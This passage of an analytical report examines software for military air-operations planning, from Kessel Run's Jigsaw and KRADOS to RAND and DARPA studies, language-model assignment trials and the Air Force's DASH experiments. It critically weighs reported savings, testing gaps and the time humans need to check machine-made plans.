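The difference can change the plan. If the value of target 2 in the example drops from 6 to 4, target 1 still ranks first and target 2 second, so the approved list is the same. But the best plan now sends both sorties to target 1, which leaves 4.8, while either way of splitting them leaves 5.2. Target 2, which would have received the better sortie, now receives none. Whoever converted the ranking into numbers made that choice, and that person could be a programmer who picked a default scale years earlier. To approve the substance of a computed plan, commanders need to see these values as well as the ranking.

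Adding up the values of separate targets also gives the wrong total when the value of destroying one depends on whether another is destroyed. If an enemy can supply its troops over either of two bridges, destroying one achieves little and destroying both achieves a great deal. In the formula, destroying the first bridge adds as much value as destroying the second. A planner can avoid this by treating the two bridges as one target, but must first notice the connection.

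Automatic systems need such values too. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes a simulated air defense in which software ranked the threats and allocated weapons without human intervention. People had made the value judgments before the simulation started. The ranking rules drew on expert opinion, such as treating a fast, low and close aircraft as a high threat, and users set a number between 0 and 1 for how serious the conflict was.

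### DARPA and RAND on automating the rest

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has had a program called Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE). As the name suggests, it addressed how to keep planning when an enemy can interfere. According to *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), air operations centers are vulnerable to such interference because each is usually a single site near the fighting, and its loss could stop the planning.

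Lingel and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, wrote their study for the Air Force command that had asked where AI could help in planning. They visited centers, interviewed staff and held workshops, but did not test a planning program. They also worked through three scenarios: suppressing enemy air defenses, disaster relief and reconnaissance with large numbers of sensors.

They concluded that the 72-hour cycle did not fit a digital world, and that future staffs would plan less in advance and more during operations. They found that staff made decisions in meetings, kept data of different classifications on unconnected systems, and relied heavily on Microsoft Office. These obstacles had little to do with algorithms. A solver that handles 10,000 targets in minutes is of little use if someone must first copy the fuel figures from a slide. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for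 Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) likewise put organizing data ahead of using AI.

Lingel and colleagues also envisioned machines passing work directly to each other with people "on-the-loop", overseeing the process and able to interrupt it. That would be a large change from the present tasking process, in which a commander must approve the MAAP before it becomes an order.

Other RAND researchers did test planning programs, though only in simulation. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. They trained it on highly simplified missions against air defenses in AFSIM, a standard Pentagon combat simulator. The program learned to coordinate aircraft, timing strikes to take advantage of jammers and decoys, but training was inefficient and sometimes collapsed.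 The researchers did not know how much computing power a realistic mission, with dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile sites, would require.

They also found that the scoring rule could change the program's behavior drastically and unexpectedly, so designers had to be careful that it captured risk and intent. This is another form of the problem of setting Vⱼ. Real missions could not easily replace the simulator as a source of training data, because air forces have flown few missions against air defenses and nearly all of them succeeded.

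*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) compares reinforcement learning with conventional optimization for routing one group of aircraft through enemy air defenses. The learned planner typically did worse, but it was better at responding when a new threat appeared, because conventional optimization has to start again when the problem changes. The study recommends using learned planners to suggest a response within seconds while people prepare a better plan by their usual methods.

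This suggests that the two kinds of software suit different parts of a center. The combat plans division has a day or more and a fairly stable list of targets, which favors optimization. The operations floor has only minutes, so a mediocre plan may be better than a good one that arrives late. But routing one group of aircraft is a small part of either job.

The Air Force Research Laboratory had also asked RAND in 2019 to examine AI for command and control. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared military planning with the games in which AI had beaten people. They argued that programs win games by exploiting regularities, and that weather and the enemy disrupt such regularities in war. They recommended combining several methods and building test environments that resemble real planning. The Air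 Force has since run timed trials comparing machine-made plans with human ones.

### Language models

A language model can take instructions in ordinary words, so it might suit the parts of a plan that are hard to write as formulas. Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tried one on the assignment problem itself. They wanted to avoid fixed weights for distance, speed and priority, because weights that work in one situation can fail in another.

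Their program regularly sent the model a description of the battle. It listed the distances and closing speeds between interceptors and targets, the time each target would take to reach the place it threatened, the threat levels and priorities, and the previous assignment. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and it had to return a list with one target for each interceptor. Ordinary code checked that the list was formatted correctly and that the target numbers were within range. If the model kept failing, the code used a conventional solver instead. A conventional guidance law steered the interceptors between decisions.

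The test of the system used one simulated two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors, ten targets that did not maneuver, and three places to defend. The interceptors stopped every target within 290 seconds. The model took one to two seconds for each decision. Conventional methods performed about as well.

This is weak evidence that the model could plan. The Hungarian algorithm could supply the starting assignment, and the model had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a program that repeated its input might also have done well. The model also relied on human value judgments, since the researchers gave it the threat levels and priorities as numbers. It determined only how to weigh them against distance and time.

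As a safeguard, the code changed any target number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one, which turns an obvious error into a valid assignment that nobody chose. Autenrieb and Ostermann also present the model's short explanations as an advantage over conventional solvers. But according to the explanation in their sample response, the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8, when the assignment is identical to the previous one in their sample prompt. The sample may be only an illustration, but it shows why a commander could not rely on the explanation without checking the plan.

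*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) starts earlier in the planning process, with the orders that set a staff's objectives. Park, Shim and Kim work for South Korea's defense ministry, a university and a state defense laboratory, and they base their design on US Army doctrine. A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the commander's intent and the stated and implied tasks. Other models would analyze terrain, weather and reports of the enemy, and estimate the positions of unobserved units. The system would then generate several courses of action, test each in a simulated war game against the enemy's most likely plan, and recommend one with its estimated losses and chance of success.

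Park and colleagues believe that reading the order requires the most precision, because a mistake there would carry into every course of action. They want the system to explain each recommendation and commanders to make the final decision. Their example, a battalion attack to take a hill and a road, does not involve the shared tankers and jammers of an air plan. They report no experiment. They would train the war-game model on plans that experts had judged best and on records of past combat, but Zhang and colleagues found that such records are scarce for attacks on air defenses.

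## Kessel Run's software and its tests, 2017 to 2025

A new group of Air Force programmers started with refueling, a part of the air plan that the basic assignment formula leaves out. In 2016 the air operations center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar was running the air war against the Islamic State, and its staff still planned each day's tanker flights on a whiteboard.

*Kessel Run* (Budden, Murray and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. One airman, nicknamed the Gonker, typed the day's missions into a spreadsheet called the Gonkulator. A planner then moved magnets and laminated cards around the board to work out how much fuel each aircraft would have. The job took six people eight hours. If a mission changed, or someone accidentally rubbed out part of the board, they had to wipe it and start again. As an indication of the planners' workload, in 2019 tankers flew about 7,000 sorties over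 Iraq and Syria and refueled other aircraft about 45,000 times, or roughly 120 times a day.

A board of outside advisers to the Pentagon visited the center in 2016. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked a commander there about his biggest concern. The commander replied, "I don't want them to erase my whiteboard." Raj Shah, who ran the Pentagon's innovation unit, was on the trip, and his unit brought in a software company called Pivotal. A joint team of Pivotal engineers and airmen flew to Qatar to work beside the planners. Less than four months later the center had a new tool, Jigsaw. The team could put it on a classified network that quickly only because the government's mapping and imagery agency already had an approved platform on that network.

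### What Jigsaw did

Airmen who used the tool described it in Air Force Magazine's *Forward Deployed* (2018). When a planner moves an icon to a new location on a touch screen, the program recalculates the plan, including how much fuel the tanker has left and what airspace is available.

Suppose the tanker on Track Elm has 70,000 pounds of fuel to give. Two flights take 20,000 pounds each and a third, Hawthorn, takes 24,000, which leaves 6,000. If a late change adds a fourth flight that needs 12,000 pounds, the tanker is 6,000 short. When planners used a whiteboard, someone had to notice the shortfall and redo the sums for every affected flight. Jigsaw does the sums at once, but the planner still decides whether to send the new flight to another tanker, give Hawthorn less fuel or launch an extra tanker.

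Users describe Jigsaw as working out the consequences of a refueling plan that the planner proposes. Official and press accounts often say it optimizes refueling, but an optimizer would search for the best plan itself. Still, planners who can redo a plan in minutes can try several versions and keep the one that needs the fewest tankers, which is probably how the tool saved fuel as well as time.

### How much it saved

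The reported savings vary, even though they all come from the Air Force or people working with it. Colonel Mike Drowley, then chief of staff of U.S. Air Forces Central (AFCENT), the Air Force command for the Middle East, gave one set of figures to Air Force Magazine. An article on AFCENT's website gives another. The table converts each set into person-hours, the number of people multiplied by the hours each worked.

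| Account | Before Jigsaw | With Jigsaw | Person-hours per daily plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowley, in Air Force Magazine | 5 or 6 people, 8 hours or more | 1 or 2 people, 2 to 3 hours | At least 40, cut to between 2 and 6 |
| Budden and colleagues | 6 people, 8 hours | 1 person, 3 hours | 48, cut to 3 |
| AFCENT | 5 people, 8 to 12 hours | 3 people, 4 to 5 hours | 40 to 60, cut to between 12 and 15 |

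An Air Force article carried by DVIDS, the military's news service, repeats the figures of six people and eight hours. Offutt Air Force Base's *595th SCS Airmen participate in DOD-Silicon Valley partnership* quotes an officer who said the old process took 22 hours a day, which may refer to the whole room's working day rather than the time for one plan. The work fell by roughly three quarters according to AFCENT's figures, and by at least 85 percent according to the others.

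The financial savings are less certain. Drowley said that the tool saved 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week, worth $750,000 to $1 million, or about $13 a gallon. That is several times the price of jet fuel, so the dollar figure presumably includes the cost of flying tankers. Budden and colleagues report that the center needed one fewer refueling aircraft, which is consistent with this. AFCENT, however, put the saving at about $200,000 a day "just in fuel," or $1.4 million a week.

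By October 2021 Kessel Run (2021), the Air Force unit that had taken over Jigsaw, was claiming more than $500 million in fuel savings. Reaching that total since the spring of 2017 would have required saving about $2.1 million a week, more than twice Drowley's upper figure. Use at other centers could account for part of the difference. Drowley gave his numbers in an interview and did not explain how they were measured. All these savings figures are best treated as rough estimates by people with an interest in the program, although even the lowest would have quickly repaid the cost of a small tool.

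By early 2018, the innovation unit had about six programs running in Qatar, including Jigsaw. Major Eric Bow, who led the targeting effects team, had spent most of his day copying and pasting between slides, spreadsheets and emails. A program called Raven automated this and cut 12 hours of work to three or four. Chainsaw merged several programs used for dynamic targeting on the operations floor into one, and cut a process from an hour or two to minutes. Its users had sent the programmers about 50 suggestions within a few months.

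### From single tools to a suite

After canceling Increment 10.2 in July 2017, the Air Force built a permanent organization around the team that had made Jigsaw. The founders named it Kessel Run, after a smugglers' route in *Star Wars*, because they expected difficulty getting through the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Kessel Run combined the office that managed the centers' software with programmers who wrote it. It opened a laboratory in Boston in May 2018.

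Unlike the earlier programs, Kessel Run decided that the government would own the new code and its design, so its programmers could fix most faults themselves. In those programs, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had both struggled with applications they could not alter.

In the spring of 2018 the Air Force gave security approval to Kessel Run's whole process, including its automated security scans and an initial assessment of each product team. Normally, a program office needs approval for each release before anyone can run it. The new approval let Kessel Run's teams release new versions continually.

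Kessel Run planned to replace TBMCS piece by piece, running new applications beside the old ones until it could switch the old ones off, which avoided a single risky changeover. Budden and colleagues point out that refueling and the other early successes covered only a small part of the tasking cycle. Kessel Run had to cover the rest before it could retire TBMCS.

The result was the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), nine applications connected by a common data layer. In a common data layer, every application reads from and writes to the same store of information, so a planner does not have to copy a change from one program to another. Public accounts identify the main applications:

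- Jigsaw plans the tankers.
- Slapshot plans fighter and bomber missions and builds the MAAP.
- Triton collects information from the other applications and turns it into an air tasking order.
- MaiTai shows commanders which aircraft and other assets are available.

Another part of the suite handles airspace planning. Staff use the suite through a website, so they do not have to be in Qatar. Colonel Frederick Coleman, who commanded the Qatar center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was the most important change, because it would let him plan from Al Udeid in the morning and from a base in South Carolina in the afternoon. It would also be harder for an enemy to disrupt planning by attacking one building.

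### Three dates in Qatar

Kessel Run delivered the suite to the Qatar center in December 2020 for trial use alongside the old system. In April 2021, Kessel Run (2021) declared it a minimum viable product, which under Pentagon rules means an early working version given to users for feedback. A colonel at Air Combat Command, which sets requirements for the centers, said at the time that the program still had "a long road ahead".

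Volpe's *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally* reports that the center first used KRADOS in real operations in early May 2021, to plan and carry out a MAAP. Air & Space Forces Magazine announced in a headline that the command could now generate air tasking orders in the cloud, but its article noted that KRADOS had not yet produced a specific order. The center still depended on TBMCS and the MAAP toolkit to produce an order.

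Coleman expected KRADOS to be fully operational in about a year, but it took 18 months. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *AFCENT's 609th AOC shifts to user-focused software suite* reports that on November 20, 2022, the 609th AOC stopped using TBMCS and began building its air tasking and airspace control orders with KRADOS alone. The announcement described four applications as operational, covering tankers, airspace, the air tasking order and the list of friendly forces. It did not give the status of the other five.

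The switch was an achievement because TBMCS and the MAAP toolkit had handled daily orders in the Middle East for about two decades, and Increment 10.2 had never reached a center. In August 2023 Kessel Run's leader, Colonel Richard Lopez, said that the Qatar center had used the suite in real operations since the switch.

### What KRADOS automates

The Air Force says KRADOS automates planning functions that people used to do by hand. Most of its examples involve moving, calculating or checking data.

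When planners used separate programs, a half-hour delay to the Hawthorn strike meant that someone had to enter the new time in the attack plan, tell the tanker planners, have them redo both refuelings, and retype the result for the production team. With shared data, the tanker planners can see the new time as soon as the strike planner enters it, Jigsaw can recalculate the fuel, and Triton can put the corrected times into the order. This removes most of the typing and many chances for error. But the jammers are still due to leave before Hawthorn arrives, and someone has to decide whether to extend the jammers' time, restore the original strike time or cancel the strike.

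Public descriptions of KRADOS do not mention a program that makes this kind of decision or searches for the best match between aircraft and targets. Coleman said the suite could, for example, show the range and weapons of F-15s alongside the availability of tankers, so that fewer people could plan more quickly. He rejected the idea that one person might someday produce an order alone in a Starbucks, because a commander would still need a team of experts to advise on the operational decision. Under the Air Force's 2024 manual, issued after the switch in Qatar, the air component commander still approves the MAAP.

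Automating entry and checking is valuable in itself. According to Coleman, TBMCS was so fragile that a misplaced comma could crash the whole system. A common data layer carries its own risk, since an incorrect fuel figure entered once can reach every application that uses it. Automatic checks therefore matter more, and testers have to examine the whole suite together, because they can learn little about the final order from a good result for Jigsaw alone.

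GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software* reports that certain planning steps took two or three hours with KRADOS, compared with eight under TBMCS. Lopez credited the saving to the suite as a whole. These figures closely match those Drowley gave in 2018 for tanker planning and may well describe the same saving, but the eight hours in Drowley's account were for planning on a whiteboard, not with TBMCS. Neither account shows that the three-day tasking cycle became shorter.

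### The Pacific

A suite that worked in Qatar might not work for a larger war. When Kessel Run declared KRADOS a minimum viable product in April 2021, it expected to involve users at every center over the following year. After the switch in November 2022, Lopez named the center in Hawaii the next major focus. In March 2023, the senior enlisted leader of the Pacific air forces visited Kessel Run to brief its staff on the region, according to DVIDS's *PACAF command chief visits Kessel Run* (2023).

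The main difficulty was scale. Steven Wert, the official in charge of the Air Force's digital programs, told reporters that the version in Qatar had not been meant for a thousand missions a day: "It's more like a couple hundred" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force's Kessel Run looks to scale multi-domain ops software suite*, 2023). A larger order is harder to plan because each additional flight may compete with the others for the same tankers, jammers and airspace.

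Kessel Run, which had only one center to serve in Qatar, also had to let several centers use one installation at the same time, which programmers call multi-tenancy. Bill Torson, who designed Kessel Run's systems for military users, described the goal as moving centers from equipment in a basement to shared cloud software (Johnson, 2023, *ACC, Kessel Run C2 leaders discuss evolution of air operation centers*). He also stressed that the United States would always fight alongside partners, and said that giving them access would take changes in policy as well as technology. In 2021 Kessel Run was working on a version for coalition partners but had no date for it.

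In August 2023 officials would not tell DefenseScoop which center would be next or when. The Pentagon's test office had earlier reported that eight more centers would have a mature version by about September 2024, but that did not happen. Individual applications spread to many sites, and a major command's staff used the new software in an exercise, but Qatar is the only center publicly known to have given up TBMCS. Public accounts do not make clear whether Hawaii ever did. In February 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that KRADOS had started to reach the centers, while their fielded software was still Increment 10.1.

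### What the Pentagon's testers found

KRADOS is the core of a larger modernization called Block 20. The other main part, AppTX, moves existing applications to the cloud so they can work beside KRADOS. The Air Force delivers Block 20 in pieces, and for several years it has intended to run the new pieces alongside Increment 10.1 until they can replace it.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wants evidence from operational tests, in which ordinary users try to carry out their mission with the system in conditions close to war while independent testers measure how well they do. Kessel Run has also held usability assessments, in which its own staff watch users try the software and collect their comments. DOT&E considers these useful for development but does not accept them as evidence that a system is ready.

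The best test evidence for KRADOS comes from an assessment on September 17 and 18, 2022, two months before the switch in Qatar. According to *Air Operations Center*, an entry in DOT&E's fiscal 2022 annual report, Block 20 produced an error-free air tasking order for the Middle East's daily operations. But the assessment was too short to show how the software would behave near peak load. DOT&E also concluded that Block 20 could not yet support all major combat scenarios, and that the arrangements for maintaining it and training its users needed more work.

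The next three annual reports added little evidence on performance. Each covers a fiscal year, which ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Test strategy for Block 20 | Observation or testing | DOT&E's finding on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Draft returned with critical comments | Two-day operational assessment | Error-free daily order, but not able to support all major combat scenarios |
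| 2023 | Revised draft returned with critical comments | Three usability assessments, no operational test | Too few data to judge |
| 2024 | Still not approved | Two usability assessments and a command exercise, no operational test | Too few data to judge |
| 2025 | Approved in September | No operational test | Too few data to judge |

Pentagon rules required the strategy to be approved before the program entered its execution phase, when it builds and delivers software. The Air Force authorized that phase in October 2021, and the program ran for almost four years without the approval. One reason for the delay was a disagreement over how two Air Force organizations would divide the testing of the centers' software. DOT&E objected in fiscal 2023 that the draft left their roles and authority unclear.

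The Air Force put off the operational test of Block 20, telling DOT&E that only Increment 10.1 was ready for one and that Block 20 would follow when it could do a center's job in every kind of conflict. DOT&E had recorded a similar plan in fiscal 2020, when the Air Force intended to hold full testing once Block 20 could replace 10.1. In 2022, DOT&E agreed that Block 20 was not complete enough for a meaningful test of major combat.

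The two sides disagreed about what to do in the meantime. DOT&E wanted independent testers at a working center every year, because the Air Force was already putting parts of Block 20 into use. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E accepted frequent observation of Block 20 as a possible substitute for a dedicated annual test, but it still wanted someone to assess what it called "the evolving risk that is being imposed on the warfighters".

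The office issued a separate report in May 2025 on the risks of fielding Block 20 early, including its concerns about testing. In four consecutive annual reports, it also recommended creating a schedule showing when each capability would be mature enough to test, and a way to record how often the system failed.

According to DOT&E's entry for fiscal 2025, the Air Force had planned to begin the operational test of Block 20 in late 2025 but moved the start to between January and March 2026 because the system was not mature enough. As of early December 2026, no result appears to be public, nor any confirmation that the test took place. DOT&E's fiscal 2026 report, probably due in early 2027, should normally cover the test.

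### Security of the cloud version

Testers have even less information about Block 20's vulnerability to cyberattacks. They looked for weaknesses at a working center in fiscal 2024 and again in February 2025. Block 20 software and hardware were there both times, but the testers could not collect usable data on them. For the 2025 visit, DOT&E blamed operational constraints, decisions about how administrators ran the system, and inadequate support from the program office.

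Since 2022, DOT&E has also asked for an assessment of the software supply chain, meaning the places and tools that programmers use to write Block 20 and send it to the centers. An attacker who got into these could alter the software before anyone installed it. Protecting them is more important because Kessel Run releases software frequently.

The missing evidence weakens one of the main arguments for KRADOS. Coleman wanted cloud software because a single building in Qatar was an obvious target. If planners can work from several bases, a missile strike on one does less damage, but all of them depend on the cloud service and the links to it. That may be a good trade, but DOT&E has too little data to tell. A center in the Pacific would also face an enemy much more capable of attacking those links than any the center in Qatar faced in 2022.

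### The case for fielding early

The Air Force's case rests largely on the history of the older systems. Lopez argued that the Pentagon used to spend five or more years developing a product end to end and found on delivery that it did not meet users' needs. Budden and colleagues count six years between identifying the requirement for Increment 10.2 and awarding the contract. By the time a program like that delivers software, operations have changed, and every correction needs another contract change.

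Kessel Run instead releases incomplete software to users and then improves it. Drowley described the first versions in Qatar as about a "60 percent solution" and said that the Air Force wanted steady progress instead of one big success. The unit also placed its own liaison officers in the centers. Major General David Harris, a former deputy air component commander for the Middle East, told the unit's staff in 2023 that when he described a problem to one of three liaison officers, "within days I had a solution" (Kessel Run, 2023). Under the old contracts, a fix could wait for the next major release.

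Coleman said in 2021 that his center took "some risk" because KRADOS was not yet the official system. The risk was fairly small then, since TBMCS was still running alongside KRADOS and the staff could go back to it, but it was larger after November 2022.

User feedback works well for the tasks users already do. Airmen in Qatar who plan a couple of hundred missions a day soon notice a confusing screen or a missing field, and they are probably better judges of these problems than a testing office. They cannot report how the suite handles a thousand missions, because they have not tried to plan that many with it, and they might not notice an intruder in the software. DOT&E wanted to test both conditions, and daily use in Qatar will provide little evidence about either, however long it continues.

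Realistic testing can matter even for an established system such as Increment 10.1. In fiscal 2022 testers found critical faults in its release 22-02. The program corrected them and tested again before installing the software at one center, where the same faults came back. The Air Force then paused the test for two months to make further repairs. DOT&E could cite this as evidence for testing in working centers, and Kessel Run as evidence that software problems appear only in the field. Both would be right, but in this case independent testers were there to identify the faults and check the repairs.

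Independent tests also produce results that developers do not want. In fiscal 2025 the Air Force's own testers judged another release of Increment 10.1, 24-09, effective with limitations but not suitable, which broadly means that it did not meet the needs of day-to-day operation and support. The next release passed on both counts. Block 20 has no comparable record from independent testers of failures and corrections, so an outsider cannot tell whether it has fewer problems than 10.1.

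Cost does not settle the argument either. Senator John McCain said in 2017 that the Air Force had spent more than half a billion dollars on Increment 10.2 without getting meaningful capability. Budget figures compiled in HigherGov's *Air & Space Operations Center (AOC)* show about $645 million for research and development on the centers from fiscal 2018 through 2025. The two amounts cover different work and can be compared only loosely, but they suggest that Kessel Run's approach was not cheap. Its advantage is that it gave one center usable software and other centers parts of it.

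### C2Core Air, the interim replacement

Block 20 was still not ready in 2025, and the Air Force chose another product, C2Core Air, to fill the gap. C2Core Air is a set of applications from the defense company Parsons that covers most of a center's work, from strategy through planning and airspace to assessment. In fiscal 2025 the program office was building it into Increment 10.1. The office planned to test it and send it to all the centers in fiscal 2026, for use until Block 20 was ready. The Air Force planned to begin that test between January and March 2026, the same quarter as the delayed test of Block 20.

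C2Core Air comes from the older line of software that KRADOS was meant to replace. According to Parsons' *C2Core*, the company developed it from the MAAP toolkit, which the Qatar center stopped using in November 2022. Two years later the Air Force approved C2Core Air for Increment 10.1, which allowed any center to install it and use it to produce air tasking and airspace control orders.

Like KRADOS, it keeps the center's information in a single database and lets staff plan through a web browser. Parsons also advertises automatic links between a commander's objectives and individual missions, and automated assessment of the results. Parsons' *Inside C2Core* (2026), a summary of a company interview, credits "embedded business rules" with saving operators time. A business rule is an instruction the software applies the same way every time, such as filling in a standard entry or rejecting a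 mission that lacks a required one. Such rules can remove a lot of repetitive work, but someone has to write them, and they do not determine which targets should get the available aircraft.

Parsons says that many centers have installed C2Core Air and that some use it in operations. It also claims that the software cut the time to publish "pre-MDTOs" (apparently a preliminary form of tasking order) from more than four days to less than 24 hours in "the largest air campaign in military history". The company does not name the campaign or explain what it counted as the start and end of publication. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 contains no independent assessment of C2Core Air.

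## Experiments with machine-made attack plans

As far as public descriptions show, people using KRADOS and C2Core Air choose which aircraft attacks which target. Since 2025 the Air Force has been testing software that recommends these pairings. The tests take place in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies write small programs during each experiment. Military crews then use the programs in a simulated battle, and researchers compare the results with those of crews working unaided.

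Most crew members are air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight from radar planes or ground stations. Their job is more like the dynamic targeting cell's than the MAAP team's, because they have minutes to respond to problems that arise during the battle.

The experiments come from the team developing the Advanced Battle Management System, an Air Force effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders. The team has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each DASH wargame in 2025 tested software for one function. The format resembles a one-week sprint planned for September 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) scheduled three days for companies to refine their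 software and two for operators to try it. The laboratory intended to judge speed, correctness, completeness and user experience against a baseline, and the companies would keep their intellectual property.

### DASH 1: which actions to consider

The first DASH, in April 2025, covered an early step that the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". Given something on the battlefield, the software had to work out which actions toward it were possible, permissible and desirable. The action might be a strike, a rescue or a delivery of supplies.

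Four companies and a team of military programmers took part, along with US and Canadian battle managers. According to the plan the Air Force Research Laboratory (2025) published beforehand, the developers would watch a crew make these decisions in a simulation and then write their tools. They could present the output in any form, as long as the recommendations stayed within limits such as rules of engagement and time.

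*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the Air Force's results. With the software, crews made decisions in a seventh of the time, on average. The programs responded to more than twice as many problems as crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Their error rate was "on par with human error", but the Air Force published neither rate.

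The crews went through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software, so they had more practice by the second run. Practice may explain part of the seven-fold gain, but probably not all of it. The output was also not a complete attack plan, since the software did not have to choose an aircraft or a weapon.

### DASH 2 and the 400-fold gain

In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon system for a target. One military team and six companies, whose names the Air Force withheld, wrote the software. When a tasking reached the crew, the software read it and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The list could include Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft.

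Crews tried the tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the developers, who revised their code between runs. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared the speed, quantity and quality of the crews' work with and without the software.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, described the results to reporters that September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. The reporter calculated a 400-fold difference from these numbers. But the general added that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. He said two weeks was too short to build in all the checks,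 and that the Air Force would allow more time for a system it meant to use.

The official account is more favorable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy on par with that of people. It reports recommendations in less than ten seconds and 30 times as many options as human teams produced. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The published figures support several different ratios:

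| What the comparison counts | People | Software | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per plan, from General Claude's figures | 5 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 400 times |
| Time to deliver the whole set of plans, from the same figures | 16 min | 8 s | 120 times |
| One crew member's estimate of the unaided process, against the official machine time | About 10 min | Under 10 s | At least 60 times |
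| Ohlund's statement | Not published | Not published | 16 times |

The 400-fold figure depends on how many plans the software makes. If it had made only three in those eight seconds, the ratio would have been 120, even though the wait would have been the same. Ohlund did not explain what his figure covered. It may include the time a person spent reading the list and choosing from it, since the final demonstrations timed crews using the software, but he attributed the gain to the machines.

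The general may also have been describing a slightly different task. He spoke of courses of action for striking a set of targets with a set of aircraft and weapons, while the official task was to rank weapon systems for each target. The two tasks overlap, because a match for a difficult target could combine two armed aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link.

The two accounts of accuracy are compatible, because the software could make mistakes and still make no more than people did. The only percentage published for DASH 2 comes from one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. The Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, but that figure is an estimate. If 70 percent was typical, about three of the general's ten plans would have been unusable. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop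 that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, and suggested that the Air Force could organize its data better.

### The time needed to check a plan

If some of the plans are wrong, somebody has to check them, and the gain in speed then depends mostly on how long the checking takes. General Claude's figures are 320 seconds per plan for staff and 0.8 seconds for the software. If checking a machine-made plan takes c seconds, the gain is 320 ÷ (0.8 + c). The last column of the table assumes that staff plans need the same check, which makes the gain (320 + c) ÷ (0.8 + c).

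| Time to check one plan | Time to make and check ten machine plans | Gain if only machine plans need checking | Gain if both kinds need checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s | 400 times | 400 times |
| 10 seconds | 1 min 48 s | 30 times | 31 times |
| 30 seconds | 5 min 8 s | 10 times | 11 times |
| 2 minutes | 20 min 8 s | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 5 minutes | 50 min 8 s | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

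The checking times here are invented, because the Air Force has not published any. Even a ten-second check of each plan removes more than nine-tenths of the 400-fold gain. With two-minute checks, reviewing all ten machine plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the staff took to make their three. Making the software faster would hardly help, since it accounts for only eight seconds of the total.

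A crew in a hurry could instead stop at the first plan that works. If 70 percent are viable and each check takes two minutes, the crew would find one in about three minutes on average, but couldn't compare several good plans. This average assumes the plans fail independently. Software that ignores the weather may make the same mistake in all ten, and then the crew won't find a usable one by checking more.

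At ten seconds each, checking all 6,000 solutions that one company produced in a single hour would take almost 17 hours. Crews therefore have to rely on the software's ranking, so the most useful measure would be how often the first few options are viable. The Air Force has not published that figure either.

Some of the most useful suggestions may also be the hardest to check, because they involve options unfamiliar to the battle manager. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said the experiment led him to consider a satellite for a task where he would normally have thought of a reconnaissance plane, which would have had to fly into danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

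### DASH 3: complete courses of action

In September 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software for a harder task, working with American, Canadian and British operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) describes the task. Given an intended effect and the weapon system already matched to it, the software had to work out what support that system needed, then build "a web of events" showing what everyone had to do and where they would end up.

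Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refueling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defenses. Choosing among these approaches is much closer to what a MAAP planner does for a flight like Hawthorn. The laboratory wanted to know how many chances to make a decision each team of people and software noticed or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how much confidence operators had in those decisions.

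*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced courses of action in less than a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. People took around 19 minutes. Of the best software's plans, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

These are the strongest published results for machine-made plans, but they compare the best software with typical human performance, which favors the machines. The Air Force gave no figures for the other programs or for the best crew, and it did not say how many plans the percentages cover, who judged them, or what made a plan viable. The reported speeds are not entirely consistent, since Ohlund called the recommendations "up to 90% faster", and 90 percent less than 19 minutes is almost two minutes.

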